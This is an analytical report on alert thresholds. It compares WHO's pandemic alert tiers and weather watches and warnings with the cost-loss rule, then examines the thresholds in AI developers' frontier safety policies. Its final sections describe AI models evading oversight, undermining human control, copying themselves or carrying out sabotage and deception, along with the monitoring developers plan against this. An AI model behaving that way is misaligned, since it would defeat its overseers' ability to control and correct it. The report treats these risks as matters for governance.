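In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It assesses severity separately, and it advises countries to act on their own national risk assessments instead of the global phase. A government facing a mild pandemic no longer has to follow a plan it wrote for a severe one. But WHO fixed this mismatch between trigger and action largely by no longer linking the two, so the new phases give governments much less guidance on what to do. This is a real loss for a government that lacks the experts to make its own assessment.

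### 2020: an alert that many countries ignored

WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and could not agree on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). On January 30 the committee agreed that it was, and WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one. WHO knew of about 7,800 confirmed cases by then, fewer than 100 of them outside China.

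The public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) that WHO declared over COVID-19 was the strongest alert it could legally give. But the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response, found that many countries essentially did not act on it. WHO began to use the word "pandemic" on March 11, 2020, 41 days after declaring the PHEIC. In a statement carried in Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* (2024), the panel's former members recalled that in many cases action came only after that. By March 11, the number of confirmed cases had grown about fifteenfold, to more than 118,000.

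"Pandemic" had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time, and using the word created no new duties. Yet governments seem to have responded to this familiar word when they had not responded to the official term.

The word "pandemic" may get too much credit for prompting governments to act, though. Italy announced a national lockdown on March 9, two days before WHO used the word, and pictures of its overwhelmed hospitals were already alarming other governments. Some of the countries that acted in mid-March would probably have done so even if WHO had never called the disease a pandemic. The evidence that governments ignored the PHEIC is much stronger than the evidence that a different word in January would have persuaded them.

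### A new tier above, and none below

In January 2022 the United States proposed broad changes to the Regulations, and other countries followed with more than 300 proposals. On June 1, 2024, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, adopted a much smaller set of changes, which took effect on September 19, 2025. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the changes and are not bound by them unless they withdraw their rejections. Seven of the eleven said they first needed parliamentary approval.

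The main change to the alerts was a "pandemic emergency" above the PHEIC. Think Global Health connects it to the slow response to COVID-19, when the Regulations had no definition of a pandemic at all. The Director-General declares one by the same process as a PHEIC, and the event must be a communicable disease that meets four conditions together:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
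- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Because a high risk is enough for the first three, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before the worst has happened.

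Member states also considered a lower tier. The idea dated from the start of the pandemic, when the committee that could not agree in January 2020 suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The US proposal would have let WHO issue regional and intermediate alerts, which Health Policy Watch's *United States fast tracks World Health Assembly proposal* compared to a yellow warning light. South Korea, New Zealand, Russia and India had similar ideas, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group.

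*To tier or not to tier*, an article on the amended Regulations, reports that negotiators discussed a three-step scale of "Public Health Alert–PHEIC–Pandemic". They later renamed the lowest step in their draft from "intermediate alert" to "early action alert". Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* reported that WHO could have issued this alert to countries for an event that fell short of a PHEIC. Member states rejected the alert and kept only the top tier.

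In the terms that weather forecasters use, the states added something like a tornado emergency and rejected the watch.

### Would an early action alert have helped?

The case for a lower tier rests on how hard it is to decide to declare a PHEIC. With only one alert available, the Director-General has to choose between a global emergency and no formal alert, and may be tempted to wait for better evidence. With a lower tier, WHO could have issued an intermediate alert in the week between the two committee meetings of January 2020, before deciding whether the outbreak was an emergency.

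A second argument concerns money and supplies. An outbreak can threaten several African countries without meeting the full criteria for a continental emergency under the system run by Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* warns that without a formal trigger, a joint response may then come late. It suggests lower alerts, such as a "Heightened Surveillance Level", that would release some funds, technical help and supplies early. It also points to mpox in September 2025, when WHO ended its PHEIC while cases were still surging in several African countries, including Ghana and Kenya. With a lower tier, WHO could have downgraded the alert instead of ending it.

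The main objection to an intermediate alert came from a committee that reviewed the Regulations during the pandemic. Its chair, Lothar Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute, told member states in November 2020 that the relevance of such an alert needed examination, according to Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies*. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021) reported that by the following spring the committee had concluded that an intermediate alert would not solve the problem of countries that fail to act on WHO's advice. Governments that did little after the highest alert would have been unlikely to respond to a lower one.

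The Third World Network complained that the wider US package would leave governments and WHO very little time to make and communicate decisions, and would remove consultation with the affected country. A poor country might reasonably fear that an early alert would bring travel bans before any help. WHO argues that such bans have no basis in science, but the Regulations still let governments go beyond its recommendations, so a country that expects to lose tourists has a reason to report less.

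The review committee was right that a new label would not by itself make governments act. The same objection applies to the pandemic emergency, which the states adopted anyway. WHO's new duties to help countries get vaccines and other health products start with any PHEIC, so under the Regulations the higher tier adds little beyond a stronger label. The amendments also have no mechanism to make countries comply. *'The World Has Won'* (Cullinan, 2024) quotes Nina Schwalbe, an independent observer of the talks, expressing "deep disappointment" about that.

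An early alert would have been most useful if it had automatically triggered an action, as alerts would under the proposal for Africa CDC. If an alert releases money for laboratory tests and protective equipment, nobody has to persuade a reluctant minister first. The skeptics had the better argument about an early action alert with no action attached, because governments might have ignored it like other announcements.

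A PHEIC used to be the highest alert, but with the new tier above it, Health Policy Watch now describes it as the second-highest. Governments that waited for the word "pandemic" before acting in 2020 might take a PHEIC to mean that they can keep waiting.

### The first test of the new tier

WHO has not yet declared a pandemic emergency. When Tedros declared the PHEIC for Ebola in May 2026, he ruled out a pandemic emergency in the same statement, and the emergency committee agreed. Both reached the same conclusion in August, although the committee called the epidemic's growth in the Congo a "grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

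The epidemic then got much worse. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Congo by November 17. On November 18, Tedros decided to continue the PHEIC. A week later, the totals had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

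Tedros gave three reasons for the PHEIC in May but none for ruling out a pandemic emergency. The most likely reason is that the outbreak did not meet the condition about wide spread. Nearly all of the deaths were in one country. The virus reached Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria, but Uganda found no new cases between mid-July and the August meeting, and by mid-November Kenya and Nigeria were counting down the 42 days needed to declare their outbreaks over.

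An epidemic can kill almost half of the people known to have caught it and still stay below the top tier, because the four conditions require both wide spread and serious harm. The 2009 flu would have met the spread condition within weeks, but WHO would have had trouble showing that it met the conditions on overwhelmed hospitals and disruption.

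## Where to set a trigger: false alarms, misses and the cost of acting

Setting a trigger means trading false alarms against missed events. Forecasters balance the two with a simple rule that compares the cost of acting with the harm that acting prevents.

### The cost-loss rule

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains the rule with Aesop's fable. A shepherd boy thinks there may be a wolf near the flock. If he calls for help, six villagers stop work for an hour, which at $10 an hour each costs the village $60. If he keeps quiet and there is a wolf, it kills three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600.

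Call the cost of acting C, the loss that acting avoids L, and the probability of the danger p. Acting costs C whether or not there is a wolf. Doing nothing costs L if there is one, which comes to p × L on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

For the village, C / L is $60 / $600, so the boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. The villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms. If they instead answered ten calls, each with a 20% chance of a wolf, they would spend $600 and save $1,200 on average, even though about eight of the calls would be false alarms.

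The best trigger differs from user to user. A city that can spend $4,000 on overnight road crews to avoid $1 million in losses should send them out whenever the chance of snow exceeds 0.4%, which is the cost divided by the loss. A family deciding whether to cancel a holiday would want a much higher chance of snow before cancelling. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* likewise says that the best probability at which to act is the user's own cost-loss ratio. Forecasters who publish a percentage let all users apply their own ratio, while those who publish only a yes-or-no alert pick one ratio for everyone, perhaps without noticing.

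By this reasoning, the Weather Service's 80% trigger for a winter storm warning looks strange. Taken literally, it suits only people whose precautions cost 80% of the loss they avoid, and few precautions cost that much. For most households, buying groceries and salt is already worthwhile during the watch.

But acting on a warning can cost more than it seems to. Before the Weather Service began drawing warnings around individual storms, a tornado warning covered whole counties. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under such warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. Each family lost little time, but the total was large because a warning applied to everyone in the area.

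### Two actions, two triggers

The rule is more useful when there is more than one possible action. The following example, for an AI developer, uses invented numbers in arbitrary units.

Suppose that releasing a model with a certain dangerous capability, without extra safeguards, would do harm worth 1,000 on average. The developer can prepare, for instance by running more tests and building filters it may not need. That costs 10 and would cut the harm by 200. It can also hold back the release, which costs a further 300 and would cut the harm by a further 600. The rule applies to each step separately:

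- Preparing pays when p is above 10 / 200, or 5%.
- Holding back the release as well pays when p is above 300 / 600, or 50%.

The table gives the average total cost, counting both the precautions and the harm that remains.

| Chance that the model has the capability | Do nothing | Prepare | Prepare and hold back | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 26 | 314 | Do nothing |
| 20% | 200 | 170 | 350 | Prepare |
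| 70% | 700 | 570 | 450 | Prepare and hold back |

The watch tier covers probabilities from 5% to 50%, where the developer should take the cheap action but not the expensive one. Above 50%, the warning tier applies.

Now suppose the developer has a single line in its policy and takes both actions when a model crosses it. Together the actions cost 310 and avoid a loss of 800, so the best place for the line is about 39%. At 30%, the developer would do nothing and bear an average cost of 300, although preparing would reduce that to 250. At 45%, it would hold back a release even though preparing alone would cost less. Moving the line cannot fix both problems, because the two actions have different ratios of cost to loss avoided.

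Even a low-cost watch action has to reduce the harm enough to justify taking it. If preparing cost 10 but cut the harm by only 12, it would not be worthwhile until the probability reached 83%. It also helps if the developer can undo the action, since its cost includes any effects that remain after a false alarm. A developer can send an extra testing team back to its usual work within a day, but customers who went to a competitor during a delay may not come back.

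Another reason to separate the steps is that the developer may soon know more. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to the choice between deciding now and waiting, which should depend on what a user gains by deciding early and how much the forecast is likely to improve. In the invented example, a developer at exactly 50% faces an average cost of 410 whether or not it holds back the release. If it prepares and then runs a perfect test before the release date, it holds back the release only when the model needs it, and the average cost falls to 260. Such a test would be worth up to 150. No real test is perfect, but better information is worth most when the decision is close and the action is expensive, which is a good reason to make further investigation part of any watch.

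### When most flags are wrong

So far p has been given, but in practice a developer would estimate it from a test. People tend to overestimate how likely a positive result is to be correct when the thing they are looking for is rare.

Suppose that 2% of new models have the capability. A test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These rates are invented too, and are not estimates for any real AI evaluation. In 1,000 models:

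| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The test flags 116 models, but only 18 of them have the capability. A flagged model therefore has about a 16% chance of having it, even though the test classifies 90% of models correctly. The other 98 flags are false alarms, and there are so many because 980 of the 1,000 models tested lack the capability. A clean result is much more reliable, since only 2 of the 884 models that pass have the capability.

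A 16% chance is still eight times the chance before the test. It is also between 5% and 50%, so in the two-step example a flag justifies preparing but not holding back the release. A developer would hold back 98 harmless models to catch 18 dangerous ones if it treated every flag as a warning, and would release those 18 with no extra safeguards if it dismissed flags because most are wrong.

Suppose the developer then gives the 116 flagged models a second test with the same error rates. It flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous models again and about 10 of the 98 harmless ones. A model with two flags has a 62% chance of having the capability, and holding it back is now worthwhile. However, more of the dangerous models are released, because about four of the original 20 don't get two flags.

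This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests consist of textbook questions, a harmless model that has memorized the textbook will pass both, and the second flag adds almost no information. A useful second test has to fail for different reasons, just as a tornado spotter looking for a funnel cloud makes different errors from radar.

The base rate also changes over time. If models improve until 30% of new ones have the capability, a model flagged by the same test has a 79% chance of having it. A trigger that suits this year's models may therefore be much too cautious or too lax for next year's, even if the test stays the same.

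### Do false alarms wear people out?

The cost-loss rule assumes that people act on every alert, which the villagers in the fable did not do. If false alarms make people stop listening, a low trigger has a drawback that the rule leaves out.

Roulston and Smith added this to the mathematics. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the trigger, so 10% respond if alerts go out at a 10% chance of danger, and everybody responds if alerts go out only when danger is certain. They also assumed that forecasts of every probability are equally common. Under these assumptions, the best trigger is about 58% even if acting costs almost nothing, because a 10% trigger covers nearly all the dangerous days but hardly anyone acts on the alerts. The UK Met Office used a 60% trigger for its early warnings of severe weather at the time. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance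 might justify this figure, which otherwise looks too high.

That result depends on how intolerant people are of false alarms. With milder intolerance, and precautions that cost 1% of the loss, the best trigger was near 30%, and using it instead of 1% cut the average cost by more than half. When events were rare and users were very intolerant, raising the trigger saved less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are seldom issued. Roulston and Smith had no data on how people's compliance changes with the trigger, and called the relationship poorly understood.

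Researchers have since looked for the effect in tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. They disagree.

The most worrying evidence on false alarms comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. Holding constant other factors, such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had, the study estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. But Simmons and Sutter had no data on how people responded to warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier there.

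For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and completed 804 interviews. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). But in most of those areas, more than half of the warnings had been false. The Weather Service does not tell people afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, so they have to judge from what they see and hear. Many of the respondents had also just lived through a real tornado.

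For every 10-percentage-point increase in a county's actual false alarm ratio, the odds that a household took any protective action were about 18% lower. People's beliefs about false alarms did not predict whether they acted, which is odd because it means they responded to something they had not accurately noticed. Trainor and colleagues called their result the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between false alarm ratios and protective behavior, but urged significant caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

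*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual share of tornado warnings that were false alarms in a county did not predict whether people there said they had acted on an alert. The study used four online surveys, conducted in the summer of 2016, of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, while the true figure for their counties averaged about 87%. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, but so were people who thought alerts were more accurate. These two results are hard to reconcile, and Lim and colleagues called their findings puzzling.

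They also asked how people felt when a tornado did not appear. The main answers were relief and gratitude. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 38% said they would second-guess it.

The two surveys conflict, because Lim and colleagues' estimates are precise enough to make an effect as large as Trainor and colleagues' unlikely, at least in the Southeast. Lim and colleagues had a much larger sample, but they relied on what people remembered doing or expected to do, while Trainor and colleagues asked about an event from a few weeks earlier. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, so the surveys provide little evidence about places where warnings are usually right.

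Researchers draw opposite lessons from this evidence. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Kevin Simmons said there was merit in cutting false alarms, even though forecasters who had raised their threshold were missing more tornadoes. The casualty figures give serious reason to think that false alarms do some harm, but nobody has shown how, and the surveys are too inconsistent to establish how much a higher trigger would help. A study by Ripberger and colleagues, described by Lim and colleagues, found that missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service just as false alarms did.

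It is unclear what any of this implies for AI. The first people to act on an alert about a model would be the developer's staff and perhaps a few officials, who can look up how often a test has been wrong and why. That might make them more patient with false alarms than households are. But a false alarm that delays a release is far more disruptive than half an hour in the basement, so the people affected will probably remember it.

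### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Most AI developers use capability thresholds that include no probability or loss. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should begin with the risk when setting thresholds.

A developer's risk threshold might be, for example, a limit on how many percentage points its model may add to the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size. The equivalent in American aviation is a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing.

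Koessler and colleagues suggest three steps for setting a capability threshold from a risk threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the ways a capability could lead to harm and estimates how likely each one is. Finally, it looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the tolerable level.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit is an added 1 in 10,000 chance of a major biological attack each year, and that 50 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack.

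| The model's capability | Added chance that each group succeeds | Added chance of an attack per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains textbook biology | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Solves practical laboratory problems | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | No |
| The same, with safeguards that stop 90% of attempts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |

The capability threshold therefore belongs somewhere between explaining textbooks and solving laboratory problems, and the developer also learns how good its safeguards need to be. It could not have learned either of these from a list of worrying abilities alone.

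Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this. A developer can compare cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and avoid spending heavily on the smaller risk. Fixing the limit before testing a model makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. The developer can also replace its safeguards with better ones without rewriting the limit. When they wrote, companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict or too loose.

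They do not want developers to rely on the risk estimates alone. Because there is little data from past incidents, the estimates come mainly from models and expert judgment, and a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to make them low. One remedy they mention is to have different experts estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can steer the total. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds.

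Britain's nuclear industry uses two risk thresholds with a middle tier between them. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In between, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is close to the cost-loss rule, weighted toward safety, and it gives operators a proportionate response before they reach the upper threshold.

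The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative later brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss what standard risk tiers for AI might look like. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It goes further than Koessler and colleagues, preferring numerical estimates wherever possible, with capability levels as the last resort. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers, so they are not entirely independent.

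The Oxford group thinks cyberattacks are a good place to start. Records of past attacks without advanced AI provide a baseline, organizations report many incidents, and AI will probably cause minor damage to weak systems before it causes major damage to strong ones. For risks with no such records, the group would write scenarios, with the complete scenario as the top tier and partial signs of it as lower tiers.

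Caputo and colleagues also want a safety buffer below each line, larger where measurement is poor and where the harm would be worse. They would sort a model into a preliminary tier before training begins, based on the computing power and data that will go into it. The developer would protect the model's weights from the start and plan other safeguards during training. This preliminary tier is much like a watch, because a forecast triggers it and the developer responds by preparing.

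The tiers rank models by expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity, so they are not quite like watches and warnings. In one of the group's examples, an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both count as acceptable. Someone who knows only the tier cannot tell which to prepare for. It would help if developers using such tiers published likelihood and severity separately.

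### No base rate and no price

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that there has never been an AI catastrophe, so nobody can work out a base rate from past cases, as forecasters can with more than a thousand tornadoes a year. The 2% base rate and the 50 groups above are made up, and a developer's real figures might not be much more reliable. If there were 5 groups instead of 50, the model that solves laboratory problems would be within the limit without any safeguards.

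It is no easier to put a number on the losses from a pandemic, or from people permanently losing control of AI systems. The Oxford group considers some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, to be inherently qualitative. Even industries with long records disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

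Multiplying probability by loss may also be the wrong way to treat very large losses. Under the cost-loss rule, a loss ten times as large justifies acting at a tenth of the probability. Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter and require an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

Nobody can set a threshold without assuming, at least implicitly, how the cost of acting compares with the harm it would avoid. Roulston and Smith make this point about weather, where any yes-or-no forecast contains a hidden guess about its users' costs and losses. Koessler and colleagues make it about AI, where companies already decide how much risk is acceptable each time they release a model. Suppose a delay costs a company $100 million, and the company will accept it only if there is at least a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. The company is acting as though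 delaying a dangerous model would avoid $500 million of harm. If its managers think the delay would avoid $100 billion of harm, they should delay once the chance reaches 0.1%.

Treating the loss as unlimited does not avoid the problem either. If the loss is infinite, C / L is zero, and the slightest possibility of danger justifies any cost. The developer would have to hold back every model, even harmless ones, and would have no use for a threshold.

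The reply is right that people are already guessing, but writing a guess down doesn't make it accurate, and readers may trust a figure with a decimal point more than they should. The main benefit of writing it down is that other people can challenge it. They can ask why a company assumed 5 groups and not 50, which is much more useful than asking whether a capability sounds frightening.

Even a large error in the estimated loss often leaves the cheaper decision unchanged. In the earlier example, the developer has one flagged model with a 16% chance of being dangerous. If the loss would be 1,000, preparing is worthwhile above a 5% chance of danger and holding back the release above 50%, so the developer should only prepare. If the loss would be 10,000, and the precautions cost the same and prevent the same share of it, the triggers fall to 0.5% and 5%, and the developer should do both. Two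 people whose estimates of the loss differ tenfold would therefore agree to prepare. They would disagree about holding back the release unless a second, independent test also flagged the model, in which case both would hold it back.

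## The tiers inside AI companies' safety policies

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each at some point done something like issuing a watch, by starting to prepare before they knew whether a model was dangerous. Google made this a standing rule. Anthropic introduced such a rule for one ability in 2024 and left it out of its 2026 policy. OpenAI's policy covers the subject in one sentence, but in August 2026 the company went from something like a watch to something like a warning over one model in 25 days.

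### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a policy the company first published in May 2024. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, for example, if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

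Google assesses each new frontier model against these levels before releasing it outside the company, though it can skip this for low-risk releases, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, it starts with a simpler check of measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has improved enough to undermine the case that the risk was acceptable.

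The full assessment relies on "early warning evaluations", which test for particular dangerous abilities. Google uses them to estimate whether a model has reached a critical level and, if not, how far away it is. The testers try to give the model the software tools and computing time that real users would, because a model tested without them can look weaker than the systems people will build with it.

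Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels because a model that crosses an alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can base these thresholds on test results, expert opinion or other information.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level, analyzes the risk, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will center on the safeguards meant for the critical level, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights from theft. This is very close to a watch, because the danger is severe and may arrive soon, and Google prepares for it without having to stop anything.

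Google applied the rule to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models disclosed that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google thought revised versions might reach that level within months. As in the cost-loss example, it prepared without holding back the release. It tested its models' cyber abilities more often and sped up work on the safeguards for the critical level while continuing to offer the model.

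### Moving the threshold after an alert

When a model sets off an alert, Google can also decide that the alert threshold was too low. If it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan "may include updating the alert threshold".

Raising the threshold is sometimes the right response. Suppose a model does well on a set of practice hacking exercises but cannot break into any real system. The exercises were too easy, and if Google kept the old threshold, every later model would set off the same false alarm. Google can also lower a threshold, or test more often, if models are improving too fast for the existing safety buffer.

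But Google would be making this decision about its own model, possibly with a release date approaching. The framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds and doesn't require Google to announce a change to one, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a change was a sensible correction or just convenient for Google. Tornado forecasters also seem to have changed how much evidence they required after 2011, but researchers could detect that from years of published scores. Google could remove most of the suspicion by publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, perhaps with a delay if the details would help attackers.

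Moving the threshold is also the only way the framework describes to end an alert. The Weather Service requires forecasters to upgrade or cancel a winter storm watch before the storm is due. Google sets no such deadline, so an alert about a model could stay in force indefinitely if the company neither finds the danger nor rules it out.

### Google's tracked levels

In version 3.1 Google added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is "significant but not severe". It has set two so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade human control.

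A model reaches the tracked level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. Google must then add safeguards, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the model's general release. At the critical level for weapons, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. Google also recommends a security standard for the model's weights at that level, designed to keep out insiders and well-resourced criminals.

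Google's tracked level for weapons works like a weather advisory. Google must be as sure that a model has reached it as it must be for the critical level, but the expected harm is smaller. Google sets alert thresholds only for critical levels, so there is no early notice of a tracked level, just as the Weather Service issues no watch for weather that is only a nuisance.

Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe", so an attack that killed 50 people could be either. The difference matters because only severe harm calls for a safety case. A weather office can use wind speed to separate a wind advisory from a high wind warning. AI harms are harder to measure, but a policy can still set a rough threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

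Google's other tracked level is less like an advisory and is partly a watch, because its definition involves likelihood. It covers a model that can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The response also fits a watch. Google periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable.

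### Anthropic's buffer and checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The company wanted a safety buffer, with tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" short of the next level. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months.

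To see why the buffer had to be larger than the gap between tests, suppose a dangerous ability first appears at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should detect early signs of it from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and finds nothing. Its next test, at four times the compute, comes at 396 units, which is late but still before the ability appears. With a threefold buffer, early signs would appear only at 200 units. A test at 199 units would find nothing, and the next would come at 796, after the ability had appeared.

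A model that showed the early signs was to get all the safeguards of the next level, with no smaller step in between.

Anthropic reviewed the arrangement after a year and found that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict abilities that precisely, so it had used observation and rough predictions. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But a longer interval needs a larger buffer, and by its own account Anthropic could not reliably measure the existing one.

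In the same revision, version 2.0 of October 2024, Anthropic created something much more like a watch. Its first policy had an autonomy threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Crossing it would have required a higher safety level. Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but it would not have to apply them yet.

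The checkpoint had the main parts of a watch: an early measurement, a stated trigger and an action that was practical to take. It was also much easier to test than the danger it was meant to warn of. Evaluators can give a model a four-hour programming task and see whether it succeeds, but it would be unsafe to let a model run uncontrolled to see whether it survives.

### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at the lower level.

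Anthropic was giving its full response to a doubt, but this was less extravagant than it sounds, because it had already done much of the preparation. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months earlier. They included four layers of protection against misuse:

- controls on who could get access with weaker restrictions
- filters that check requests and answers as they happen
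- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a procedure for responding quickly when someone finds a way around the other layers

By the time Anthropic had to decide, it had already done much of this work, so switching the safeguards on cost much less than building them from nothing would have. Under the cost-loss rule, a lower cost of acting justifies acting at a lower probability. The months of preparation were in effect the watch, although Anthropic didn't call them that and no test result had prompted them.

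The episode looks less cautious because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, eight days before the activation. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change minor and left the rest of the standard in place. But a company that can reduce what it must do shortly before the trigger is met has not fully committed itself in advance.

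Anthropic took a smaller precautionary step over AI that can do AI research. In March 2025 it had split its threshold for this ability into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. If a model reached the first level, Anthropic would have to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It could therefore start the report without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

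This is a sensible design for a watch. Judging whether a new model is clearly more capable than an old one is usually much easier than judging whether it can replace a junior researcher. A written analysis of the risk is also worth having even if the threshold turns out to be some way off.

### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. For each capability threshold, the new one recommends that any developer "make a strong argument" that the risk is under control. It has no fixed list of safeguards for each future safety level. Anthropic also gave up some unconditional commitments, including the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were not ready, because it did not think one company alone could keep the overall risk low.

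The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It lists four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers helping people with basic training make known kinds of weapons. The higher one covers helping a well-funded team invent a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. The higher threshold involves both more severe harm and more skilled users.

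The threshold for misaligned AI (systems that might act against their developers' intentions) is different because its definition includes likelihood. A company reaches it when its AI systems have enough access and ability that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. While the risk is only plausible, a fairly simple argument may be enough, perhaps that the systems cannot yet carry out sabotage unnoticed. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need more support, such as limits on the systems' access, monitoring of their behavior, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive people.

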